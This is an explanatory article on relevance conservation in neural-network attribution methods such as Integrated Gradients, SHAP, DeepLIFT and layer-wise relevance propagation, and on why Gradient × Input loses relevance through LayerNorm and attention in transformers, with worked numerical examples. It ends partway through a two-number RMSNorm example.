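# Relevance conservation in explanations of transformer predictions

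## What does it mean for an explanation to add up to the model's output?

An attribution explains one output of a neural network by giving each input a score for how much it contributed. Relevance conservation is the requirement that these scores sum to that output. The idea dates from the 1950s in cooperative game theory, and several methods published between 2015 and 2017 brought it into deep learning. It is now used with transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

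People use attributions to check what a prediction is based on. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network that diagnoses a condition from a medical image. An attribution could show the doctor which part of the image led to the diagnosis.

### One prediction, divided into shares

Suppose a transformer sorts film reviews into positive and negative. It reads a review as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a logit for each class, meaning a raw score that a final step would turn into a probability. For the review "a dull plot but superb acting", the logit for "positive" is 2.0. An attribution method might divide it as follows (the numbers are invented):

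| Token | a | dull | plot | but | superb | acting | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.0 | −1.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

Each score is the relevance of its token. If f(x) is the output for input x and Rᵢ is the relevance of input i, conservation is the equation

f(x) = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ = Σ Rᵢ.

This property has several names. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, list "completeness" and "efficiency" as synonyms, and Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give another, "summation to delta".

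The equation gives the scores a unit, so we can say that "superb" added 2.2 to the logit and "dull" took away 1.1. If the scores didn't have to satisfy it, someone could multiply them all by ten without changing the ranking of the words, but the resulting 22 for "superb" would mean nothing in particular. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) say in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that completeness gives meaning to both the magnitude and the sign of a score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan think the property is clearly desirable when people use the output as a number, as when a model estimates insurance premiums from credit data. The case is weaker when only the winning label matters.

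The equation is also only a single constraint on six scores, so five of them can take any value as long as the sixth makes up the difference. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015), which introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), illustrates the problem with a linear classifier. It divides the classifier's output in proportion to the size of each term, ignoring the signs. If the numbers in the table were the terms of such a classifier, "superb" would now receive 1.0 and "dull" would receive +0.5. The total would still be 2.0, but "dull" would be scored as praise. Bach and colleagues conclude that a conserving decomposition is not unique and may not be meaningful. They suggest adding other constraints, for example that a larger contribution should never receive a smaller share.

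### Baselines: adding up to what?

Most methods that satisfy conservation divide up the difference between the model's output for the actual input and its output for a baseline, an input that represents the absence of information. The comparison is useful because identifying a cause usually involves imagining the situation without it. Since a network cannot simply run with an input missing, the user picks a baseline instead, often a black picture for images or a sequence of zero vectors for text.

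The oldest version is the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a team's winnings. Each player's share is the change in winnings when that player joins, averaged over every order in which the players could join. The shares add up to what the full team wins, a property called efficiency. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applies the rule to models in a method called SHAP, with input features as the players. Its version of conservation, called "local accuracy", is f(x) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ, where φᵢ is the share of feature i and φ₀ is the average prediction when no feature is known. The features' shares therefore add up to f(x) − φ₀.

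Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x and accumulates the gradient on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes with input i. Adding up a function's rate of change along a path gives its total change, so the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which also compares two inputs but avoids the integral. It runs the network once on a reference input, records every neuron's activation, and then traces the differences from those recorded values back to the inputs. Its scores also sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called summation-to-delta.

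LRP starts from f(x) itself, passes that quantity backward by fixed rules, and requires no baseline from the user. However, Lundberg and Lee describe LRP as equivalent to DeepLIFT with every neuron's reference activation set to zero, so it still has a comparison point. That point is slightly odd, since a network with constant terms in its layers will not usually produce all-zero activations for any real input. In practice, dividing the difference from a baseline can be almost the same as dividing the output, because Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline whose output is near zero.

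The choice of baseline affects both the total and each input's share of it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients assigns ½ to each input. With (1, 0), it assigns 0 to the first and 1 to the second, because only the second input differs from the baseline. In both cases, the attributions sum to 1, the difference between the function's values at the input and at the baseline.

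Two methods that use the same baseline can still divide the output differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the minimum of two inputs, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to the input, where x₁ is always the smaller, so it credits x₁ with the entire output of 1. The Shapley value switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over both orders. The output rises only when the second input is switched on, so each input gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, acknowledge that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

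### Why "axiom"?

The literature calls conservation an axiom, meaning something closer to a "desirable characteristic" than a self-evident truth. Sundararajan and colleagues, who gloss the word that way, turned to axioms because they distrusted experiments. If someone deletes the pixels with the highest scores and the prediction collapses, the attribution may have been right, or the network may have failed because it was never trained on images with missing pixels. They found no test that could separate the effects of a damaged input, a model error and a bad attribution method. So they stated the properties a good method must have and checked which methods met them.

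Conservation alone does not rule out many methods, so it is combined with other conditions. Common ones are linearity (the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their scores) and the dummy axiom (an input that never affects the output gets zero). The 2017 paper argued that only methods that integrate gradients along a path satisfy such conditions, but other researchers then found counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn present a repaired version with one further condition, that no input gets a negative score if the function never falls on the way from baseline to input. For smooth functions of a standard class, the only methods that satisfy the full set are averages over paths on which no input reverses direction. These theorems are solid, but they only identify which methods satisfy the chosen conditions, without giving a reason to choose them.

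A method can also satisfy one axiom and violate another. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks that compute the same function receive the same attributions, even if they are built differently, and they show that LRP and DeepLIFT violate this requirement. Someone who accepts LRP because it conserves relevance is therefore ranking conservation above this requirement.

Ancona and colleagues define a stricter condition than conservation, called Sensitivity-n. It requires the scores of every group of n inputs to sum to the change in output when exactly that group is removed. Conservation relative to a baseline is a modest requirement by comparison, because it covers only the group containing all the inputs. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP and the other methods they study satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only if the model behaves linearly, because one score per input cannot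 represent an effect that two words have only in combination.

The conservation axiom is partly justified by definition, since anyone who asks for shares of a number has asked for shares that add up to it. This argument is hard to dispute but establishes little. A more ambitious defence is that methods which conserve relevance are better at finding the inputs a model relies on. Only experiments can support that claim, and they carry all the difficulties that made Sundararajan and colleagues wary of them.

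### Gradient × Input

The simplest method to test against the axiom is Gradient × Input, which multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to it:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

For a linear model without a constant term, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, the derivative with respect to xᵢ is the weight wᵢ. Multiplying it by the input gives the relevance wᵢxᵢ, and the relevances sum exactly to f(x). Ancona and colleagues use a model of two investments whose value after ten years is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. With $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the shares are $105,000 and $10,000, and the total is $115,000 (the paper misprints the second share as $1,000). The gradient alone ranks the second investment higher, which is the right ranking for deciding where to put the next dollar. Gradient times input instead shows how much of the present total came from each investment.

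Conservation also holds for some nonlinear models. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove that Gradient × Input equals Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline for any network in which scaling the input scales the output by the same factor, so that f(αx) = αf(x) for every α ≥ 0. Networks built from linear layers and ReLU units, which pass positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, have this property if their constant terms are removed. Differentiating both sides of f(αx) = αf(x) with respect to α and setting α to 1 gives Σ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ = f(x), so the attributions sum to the output. Sarpong and Commey's survey is therefore too narrow in saying that Gradient × Input is complete only for linear models.

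Outside this class, Gradient × Input scores can sum to less or more than the output. Sundararajan and colleagues consider f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the output is 1 but the gradient is 0, so Gradient × Input gives the input a score of 0. For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), each input receives a score of 1, so the scores sum to twice the output.

### The parts of a transformer

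A transformer contains constants, products and some divisions. It first replaces each token with an embedding, a learned vector that often has hundreds or thousands of entries and includes information about the token's position. An attribution treats these entries as the inputs and assigns relevance to each one. Ali and colleagues add up the relevance of all the entries in a token's vector to get one score for the token.

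Attention is the part that moves information between tokens. From each token's vector xᵢ the model computes three others by multiplying it with learned matrices: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. To update token j, it compares the query of j with the key of every token i, which gives a matching score sᵢⱼ = qⱼ·kᵢ/√d, where d is the length of the key vectors. The softmax function then turns these scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1:

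aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sₘⱼ).

Matching scores of 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. The output for token j is the weighted average of the values, yⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼvᵢ. Ali and colleagues emphasise that a token influences the result in two ways. Its value is included in the average, and its query and key help to set the weights. A layer usually runs several of these computations in parallel, and each one is an attention head.

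Normalisation keeps the numbers in a workable range. LayerNorm takes a token's vector, subtracts the mean of its entries and divides by their standard deviation:

yᵢ = (xᵢ − mean) / √(variance + ε),

where xᵢ is now a single entry and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A learned rescaling and shift usually follow. RMSNorm, common in recent language models, skips the subtraction and divides by the square root of the mean squared entry. With either one, doubling the whole vector leaves the normalised entries almost unchanged.

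The feed-forward block follows attention and processes each token separately. In its basic form, it applies a linear layer, a nonlinear function such as ReLU or a smoother alternative, and a second linear layer. Skip connections add the input of both the attention step and the feed-forward block to their respective outputs, giving x + block(x). This addition preserves conservation because it is linear; Hesse and colleagues write it as a matrix multiplication.

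Bias terms can prevent an explanation's scores from adding up to the model's output. Many linear layers compute Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a learned vector that doesn't depend on the input. For a linear model f(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b, the Gradient × Input scores sum to f(x) − b, so b is not attributed to any input.

### Global and local conservation

The equation f(x) = Σ Rᵢ, called global conservation, involves only the inputs' relevance scores and the network's output. It can be measured with the conservation ratio, the sum of the scores divided by the output, which is 1 when the equation holds. Integrated Gradients achieves global conservation (relative to its baseline) without any rule about the layers in between.

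Local conservation is a stronger condition, which requires every layer or component to pass on exactly as much relevance as it receives. For a component with inputs xᵢ and outputs yⱼ, this means Σ R(xᵢ) = Σ R(yⱼ). Bach and colleagues go further and apply the condition to single neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons with relevances 3 and −1. Conserving relevance across the layer requires only that the previous layer receive 2 in total. If each neuron must also conserve relevance, the first has to distribute 3 among its inputs and the second −1.

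If every layer conserves relevance, so does the whole network, because the total at the output is preserved at each step down to the inputs. But the whole network can conserve relevance even when its layers don't. If one component doubled the relevance and another halved it, the conservation ratio would still be 1, even though the scores between them would be wrong by a factor of two. Checking each component is also more useful for fixing an explanation method, because it shows where relevance appears or disappears, while a bad global sum shows only that this happens somewhere. Ali and colleagues checked Gradient × Input this way and traced the main losses and gains in a transformer to attention heads and LayerNorm.

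## How does layer-wise propagation keep the total constant?

LRP builds local conservation into its procedure. The output neuron starts with relevance f(x), and each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed into it. Bach and colleagues define LRP by this conservation requirement rather than by a specific formula, so any division that meets the requirement counts as LRP.

### The basic rule

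Take a linear layer without bias terms, which would absorb part of the relevance. Neuron i in the lower layer has the value xᵢ, and the weight wᵢⱼ connects it to neuron j in the layer above. Its contribution to j is zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ, and all the contributions to j add up to zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ. The basic rule, often written LRP-0, divides the relevance of j in proportion to these contributions:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ.

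Bach and colleagues call Rᵢ←ⱼ a message from neuron j to neuron i. Neuron i usually feeds several others and receives a message from each. Its relevance is the sum of these messages, Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢ←ⱼ.

To see that the layer conserves relevance, add up everything the lower neurons receive:

Σᵢ Rᵢ = Σᵢ Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ = Σⱼ Rⱼ · (Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) / zⱼ = Σⱼ Rⱼ.

The middle step swaps the order of the two sums, so that the messages are grouped by the neuron that sends them instead of the neuron that receives them. The contributions to j add up to zⱼ, so the fractions add up to 1 and the messages from j add up to Rⱼ. Repeating the argument for every layer shows that the relevances of the inputs add up to f(x).

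The proof only requires the fractions to add up to 1. In *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) write the fractions of a layer as a matrix with one column for each upper neuron, and call a method relevance-conserving if every column sums to 1. Propagation through the whole network is then a product of such matrices. Many different rules conserve relevance because the entries don't have to come from the contributions zᵢⱼ.

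### A small network with numbers

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, three hidden ReLU neurons and one output.

| Hidden neuron | Weights from x₁ and x₂ | Contributions of x₁ and x₂ | Sum | After ReLU | Weight to output | Contribution to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 3, −1 | 3, −2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| h₂ | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| h₃ | −2, 0.5 | −2, 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

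The output is 2 + 3 + 0 = 5, so the relevance to divide is 5. The basic rule assigns 2 to h₁, 3 to h₂ and 0 to h₃, which was inactive.

In the next step, h₁ divides its relevance of 2 between x₁ and x₂. These inputs contributed 3 and −2 to its total of 1, so x₁ receives (3/1) · 2 = 6 and x₂ receives (−2/1) · 2 = −4. Neuron h₂ divides its relevance of 3 into 1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. So x₁ has 6 + 1 = 7 and x₂ has −4 + 2 = −2, which sum to 5.

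The score of x₂ is negative because x₂ reduced h₁, which was raising the output. Bach and colleagues point out that a message changes sign whenever a contribution has the opposite sign to the neuron's total. In this case the score also fits the network's behavior, since the output rises from 5 to 7 if x₂ drops to zero while x₁ stays at 1.

However, h₁ had only 2 units of relevance and passed 6 and −4 to its inputs. If those inputs had contributed 3 and −2.9, which nearly cancel, the 2 units would have become 60 and −58. Conservation fixes the sum of the scores but doesn't limit how large each one can be.

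### Activation functions and skip connections

The calculation above used the identity rule, which passes relevance unchanged through the ReLU units. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) explain in *AttnLRP* that an element-wise activation function has one input and one output, so the input receives all the relevance. The same rule covers smoother functions, and Binder and colleagues report that it works in practice for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers. The activation function still affects the explanation indirectly, because it determines how large the neuron's value is and therefore how much relevance the neuron gets from the layer above.

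The same principle also applies to skip connections. They add the two branches, which is a linear operation, so each branch receives relevance in proportion to its value. If the skip branch has a value of 3 and the block outputs −1, and their sum has a relevance of 2, the branches receive 3 and −1, which still total 2. The relevance sent into the block is propagated back to its input x, where it is added to the relevance from the skip branch.

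Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, prefer to divide relevance in proportion to absolute value. They work with ResNet, an image network in which some skip connections also transform their input. Their rule would give the two branches 1.5 and 0.5, and an equal split, which they also considered, would give 1 and 1. Both conserve relevance, but dividing by absolute value treats the block as if it had raised a number that it lowered. Bach and colleagues' division of a linear classifier without regard to sign has the same fault. Otsuki and colleagues chose their rule based on preliminary experiments.

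### Why the basic rule equals Gradient × Input

In the example, the derivative of the output is 2·3 + 1·1 = 7 with respect to x₁ and 2·(−1) + 1·1 = −1 with respect to x₂. Multiplying each derivative by its input gives 7 and −2, the same scores as the basic rule. The two methods agree for every bias-free ReLU network, an observation that Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, trace to work by Shrikumar and others in 2016.

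The proof goes backward through the layers. At the output, relevance is f(x) and the derivative of the output with respect to itself is 1, so the two methods agree. Now suppose they agree at some layer, so that Rⱼ = xⱼ · ∂f/∂xⱼ for every neuron j in it. For an active ReLU neuron xⱼ = zⱼ, and the basic rule gives the layer below

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · xⱼ · ∂f/∂xⱼ = xᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · ∂f/∂xⱼ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ,

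where the last step is the chain rule. Inactive neurons add nothing on either side. The methods therefore agree one layer further down, and so on to the inputs.

The term xⱼ cancels against zⱼ because ReLU is homogeneous of degree one, meaning that f(αx) = αf(x). The same property makes Gradient × Input conserve relevance in these networks.

LRP's basic rule is therefore nothing new on these networks. It also has the weaknesses of gradients, which become noisy in deep networks because they change abruptly between neighbouring inputs. Samek, Arras and colleagues add in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that this kind of explanation implicitly compares the input with a point close to zero. According to them, this point is usually too far from the input to put the prediction in context, which leads to spurious negative scores.

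### Rules for noise and negative evidence

The ε-rule adds a small stabiliser to the denominator, with the same sign as zⱼ:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ.

Bach and colleagues introduced the stabiliser ε because the basic rule can produce unlimited scores when zⱼ is close to zero. Negative evidence keeps its sign under the stabilised rule. The stabiliser absorbs a share ε / (|zⱼ| + ε) of each neuron's relevance, so the rule conserves relevance only approximately. It mainly damps neurons whose inputs nearly cancel. With ε = 1, far larger than numerical stability requires, h₁ would lose half its relevance and h₂ a quarter. A very large ε would absorb almost all the relevance.

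The γ-rule gives extra weight to positive contributions. Writing z⁺ for the positive part of z, which is z itself if positive and zero otherwise, it is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ + γzᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ (zₖⱼ + γzₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ.

Under the γ-rule, the fractions still add up to 1. With γ = 1, the contributions 3 and −2.9 count as 6 and −2.9, so a neuron with a relevance of 2 sends out about 3.9 and −1.9, instead of the 60 and −58 it sends under the basic rule. Achtibat and colleagues use the γ-rule on the linear layers of vision transformers, where they found noise to be a serious problem. They saw no visible noise in language models and use the ε-rule there. The γ-rule can itself break down in neurons with a negative total, which can carry relevance if the activation function is smooth. For example, if the contributions are 1 and −2, γ = 1 makes the denominator zero.

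As γ grows, negative contributions count for less and less, and in the limit they vanish. This gives the z⁺-rule:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺ · Rⱼ.

If the output is positive, no score can now be negative. Binder and colleagues prove that the scores stay between zero and the output, however large the network's weights are. Bounds on the gradient, by contrast, grow with the weights. But without negative scores, the explanation can no longer show evidence against a prediction.

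The αβ-rule of Bach and colleagues is a compromise that, in its now usual form, divides α times a neuron's relevance among the positive contributions and −β times its relevance among the negative ones, with α − β = 1. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z⁺-rule. For other values, the total is conserved only if the neuron has contributions of both signs. With α = 2 and β = 1, h₁ would correctly pass on 4 − 2 = 2, but h₂ has no negative contributions and would pass on 6 instead of 3, unless the software handles this case separately.

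Applying these rules to the small network gives the following scores. The w²-rule, which distributes relevance in proportion to squared weights, comes from deep Taylor decomposition, the theory described below.

| Rule | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule (= Gradient × Input) | 7 | −2 | 5 |
| ε-rule with ε = 1, lower layer only | 3.75 | −0.5 | 3.25 |
| γ-rule with γ = 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
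| z⁺-rule | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| w²-rule in the lower layer | 3.3 | 1.7 | 5 |
| Equal split between the inputs | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

Five of the six rows conserve relevance exactly, but they differ on whether x₂ supported the output. The ε-rule loses a third of the total but gives the correct sign for x₂'s effect, which the γ-rule and z⁺-rule get wrong. The equal split conserves relevance without using the network's weights at all. A user could not choose among the five conserving rules from a conservation check alone.

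### Deep Taylor decomposition

Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, tried to supply the missing reason for choosing a rule. They acknowledged that the original choice of rules had been mainly heuristic. Their starting point is the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a reference point x̃ by a straight-line formula:

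f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ).

If x̃ is a root point, where f(x̃) = 0, the terms of the sum add up to the whole output and can serve as relevance scores. For an image classifier, a good root point would be the same picture with only the detected object removed. Finding such a point for an entire deep network is difficult, and the approximation error breaks conservation.

Montavon and colleagues therefore expand each neuron's relevance separately, as a function of that neuron's inputs. They look for a nearby point where the relevance is zero and use the expansion there to divide the relevance among the inputs. The expansion is exact for an active ReLU neuron because the neuron is linear in its inputs.

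Different root points lead to different rules. Neuron h₁ computes 3x₁ − x₂, which is 1 at the input (1, 2). The nearest root point, where the neuron's output is zero, is (0.7, 2.1). Moving there changes x₁'s contribution by 0.9 and x₂'s by 0.1, so x₁ receives 90% of the relevance and x₂ receives 10%. This 9:1 split matches the ratio of the squared weights, and dividing relevance in that ratio is called the w²-rule. If only inputs with positive weights may be reduced, the root point is (⅔, 2). Only x₁ has changed, so it receives all the relevance, as under the z⁺-rule. The basic rule corresponds to the root point (0, 0).

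The theory requires that scores are never negative and that their total is conserved. Montavon and colleagues say that non-negativity amounts to assuming a model without contradictory evidence, which would be a strong assumption for a film review containing both "superb" and "dull". They also note that the two conditions don't determine a rule, because giving the entire output to the first pixel of every image satisfies both.

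One test of conservation used a network with one hidden layer, trained to output 100 if an image contained a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distractor, and 0 otherwise. The deep Taylor rules tested produced pixel scores that summed to the output, while a single expansion around the nearest root of the whole network left a large part of the output unaccounted for. For deeper networks, the derivation also assumes that each neuron's relevance is its value times a positive constant.

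### The objection to the root points

Sixt and Landgraf argue that the theory does not justify the rules in deep networks. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one. The expansion is exact only if the root point lies in the same region as the input, and in a deep network these regions can be tiny. They prove that expanding layer by layer doesn't enlarge the regions.

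They then show that the theory has a problem whether or not the root points move with the input. If the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the procedure reduces to the gradient times the distance from the root point, which is essentially Gradient × Input. If the root points move, the rate at which they move enters the relevance of the next layer down. The theory hardly restricts that rate, so a suitable choice of root points can produce any explanation.

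Sixt and Landgraf also checked the root points of the standard rules. They built a network with three layers of ten neurons and random weights, and compared the gradient at each root point with the gradient at the input for 1,000 random inputs. With the γ-rule at γ = 1, the gradients matched for only 38.7% of the root points. Equal gradients are necessary but not sufficient for two points to share a region, so the share of root points in the same region as their input may be lower. The network was untrained, so the percentage is weak evidence about real models, but a single counterexample shows that the rules don't guarantee valid root points.

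A second experiment used a trained network that answered questions about images of simple objects with 93.5% accuracy. Sixt and Landgraf computed z⁺ heatmaps for the correct answer, for a wrong answer of the same type and for a different question. The heatmap changed with the question but looked the same for both answers. This happens because the z⁺-rule multiplies matrices without negative entries, and after many layers such a product has nearly the same pattern in every column. Relevance therefore reaches the pixels in about the same proportions whichever answer it starts from. The pixel relevances can add up to the correct total for each answer even when the heatmap contains almost no information about which answer it explains.

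The criticism is convincing against the claim that theory determines the right rule, but it doesn't affect the proof of conservation, which does not use Taylor expansions. Researchers still use the framework. Achtibat and colleagues derive their transformer rules within it, but they assume a constant reference point and treat the expansion as a way to make each operation linear.

### Backward propagation as a game

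*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) instead describes the backward pass as a game in which two players trace paths from the output toward the inputs. At each neuron, the player whose turn it is chooses whether to stop or continue, and the turn passes to the other player when the path crosses a negative weight. An input's score is the weight of the paths that reach it on one player's turn minus the weight of those that reach it on the other's.

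In one version, the two players only decide when to stop, and the network's weights set the odds of each move. When both play optimally, the scores equal the gradient. In another version, the players also choose the route, and the payoff for moving to an input includes the logarithm of its contribution. Because the game rewards some randomness, players choose each move with a probability proportional to exp(payoff / τ), where τ is a temperature. At τ = 1 the exponential cancels the logarithm, so the probabilities are proportional to the contributions, as in LRP. The paper proves that this game reproduces the entire αβ family on ReLU networks, whereas deep Taylor decomposition had justified only the z⁺-rule. The stabiliser ε can be interpreted as an option to leave the game for a payoff of log ε.

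The game also leads to new rules. Lowering the temperature τ concentrates relevance on the strongest paths. For example, contributions of 1 and 2 receive shares of ⅓ and ⅔ at τ = 1, but ⅕ and ⅘ at τ = 0.5. On a vision transformer, the best variant put 71% of its relevance inside the outline of the pictured object, compared with 64% for the best existing methods. But AttnLRP and the γ-rule did better in tests that remove the highest-scoring pixels and measure the effect on the prediction. Relevance inside the outline matches what people expect to see, but the model may well have relied on the background.

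*Playing the Network Backward* replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output, and measured how far the distribution of paths moved. The distribution shifted as soon as the first layer was randomised, and the shift soon approached the level for fully random networks. But the heatmap from the standard αβ-rule still had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the original after every layer had been randomised, because adding up the paths into one score per pixel had hidden most of the change.

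The exact results cover ReLU networks, and they extend to transformers only if the attention weights and normalisation statistics are held fixed. According to the paper, a network's architecture also does not determine a single game. Changing the players' options or payoffs can give a different rule, much as choosing another root point can in deep Taylor decomposition.

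## Why does Gradient × Input stop adding up inside a transformer?

On a ReLU network without bias terms, Gradient × Input conserves relevance and gives the same scores as LRP's basic rule. In a transformer, LayerNorm and attention heads break conservation. Almost no relevance gets through LayerNorm, while an attention head can pass on more or less than it receives. Ali and colleagues showed both effects by testing one component at a time.

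### The chain rule as a relevance rule

Take any component with inputs xᵢ and outputs yⱼ, and let f be the logit to explain. Gradient × Input gives the inputs R(xᵢ) = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ and the outputs R(yⱼ) = yⱼ · ∂f/∂yⱼ. The chain rule connects the two gradients:

∂f/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ) · ∂f/∂yⱼ.

Multiplying both sides by xᵢ and writing ∂f/∂yⱼ as R(yⱼ)/yⱼ turns this into

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ) · (xᵢ/yⱼ) · R(yⱼ),

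where 0/0 counts as 0. This has the form of an LRP rule, with (∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ) · (xᵢ/yⱼ) as the fraction of yⱼ's relevance that goes to xᵢ. For a linear layer it is the basic rule, so apart from their bias terms, linear layers are not the problem.

A component conserves relevance if the fractions for each output add up to 1, which means that

Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ = yⱼ.

The left side is the rate at which yⱼ changes when all the inputs grow by the same percentage. If multiplying the inputs by α multiplies the output by αᵏ, this rate is k · yⱼ, and the component passes on k times the relevance it receives. So you can quickly test a component by doubling its inputs and seeing how the output changes.

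| Component | Output when all inputs double | Relevance passed on, relative to relevance received |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer or ReLU, without bias | Doubles | 1 |
| Product of two such outputs | Quadruples | 2 |
| Ratio of two such outputs | Stays the same | 0 |

Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) prove in *LibraGrad* that products double relevance and ratios reduce it to zero, even when bias terms also receive scores. The doubling affects many recent language models because their feed-forward blocks multiply the outputs of two branches.

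Smooth activation functions have no fixed k. SiLU, for example, multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the input. At x = 1 its output is 0.731, but Gradient × Input assigns the input 0.928. Mehri and colleagues found that this mismatch matters little in practice, because inputs often fall in ranges where the multiplier is nearly constant.

### LayerNorm and the collapse of relevance

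LayerNorm is close to a ratio. Apart from its learned rescaling and shift, it has two steps. The first subtracts the mean, giving x̃ᵢ = xᵢ − mean(x). This step is linear, so it does not change the total relevance, although *RelP* (2025), which uses LRP to find circuits in language models, and *Playing the Network Backward* both name the mean as well as the variance as a cause of the problem.

The second step divides by s = √(ε + Var[x]):

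yⱼ = x̃ⱼ / s.

A change in x̃ᵢ affects the numerator of yᵢ, and it also affects the denominator of every output. The derivative therefore has two terms:

∂yⱼ/∂x̃ᵢ = δᵢⱼ/s − x̃ᵢx̃ⱼ/(N·s³),

where N is the number of entries and δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Now multiply by x̃ᵢ and add over i. Since the average of the x̃ᵢ² is Var[x],

Σᵢ x̃ᵢ · ∂yⱼ/∂x̃ᵢ = x̃ⱼ/s − x̃ⱼ·Var[x]/s³ = yⱼ · (1 − Var[x]/(ε + Var[x])).

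The factor in brackets equals ε/(ε + Var[x]) and is the same for every output, so

Σᵢ R(xᵢ) = ε/(ε + Var[x]) · Σⱼ R(yⱼ).

This is Proposition 3.2 of Ali and colleagues, who call the effect "relevance collapse". The constant ε is normally tiny. With ε = 0.00001 and a variance of 1, about one part in 100,000 of the relevance remains. Half would remain only if ε were as large as the variance.

Gradient × Input stops adding up to the logit because normalisation is designed to remove differences in scale. Doubling a vector before LayerNorm leaves the output almost unchanged, and the later layers receive only that output, so the logit barely changes either. The sum Σ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ measures how sensitive the logit f is to the scale of x, so it is almost zero whatever the logit is. Insensitivity to scale is useful in training. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), which introduced RMSNorm,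 shows that rescaling a layer's inputs leaves the gradient of its weights unchanged.

The gradient through a normalisation layer is perpendicular to the layer's input. The formula for LayerNorm's gradient in *Observable Propagation* (2023) contains a projection that removes the component along the centred input. For the normalisation just before a language model's output, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) prove in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* that the gradient of any differentiable loss is perpendicular to the last hidden state when ε = 0. The same argument applies to a single logit, so in such a model the Gradient × Input scores at the last hidden state sum to zero.

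Ali and colleagues define N as the number of tokens, but LayerNorm in language models normalises each token's vector separately, as the formulas of Kanavalau and colleagues show. By the same algebra, each token's score, which is the sum of the relevance of its entries, is then almost zero, and not only the total for the sentence.

### A two-number example

RMSNorm gives a simple example of the effect. For the input x = (3, 4), ignoring ε, the root mean square is r = √((9 + 16)/2) ≈ 3.54, so the outputs are y₁ = 3/3.54 ≈ 0.849 and y₂ = 4/3.54 ≈ 1.131. Suppose the logit is their sum, f = y₁ + y₂ ≈ 1.98.

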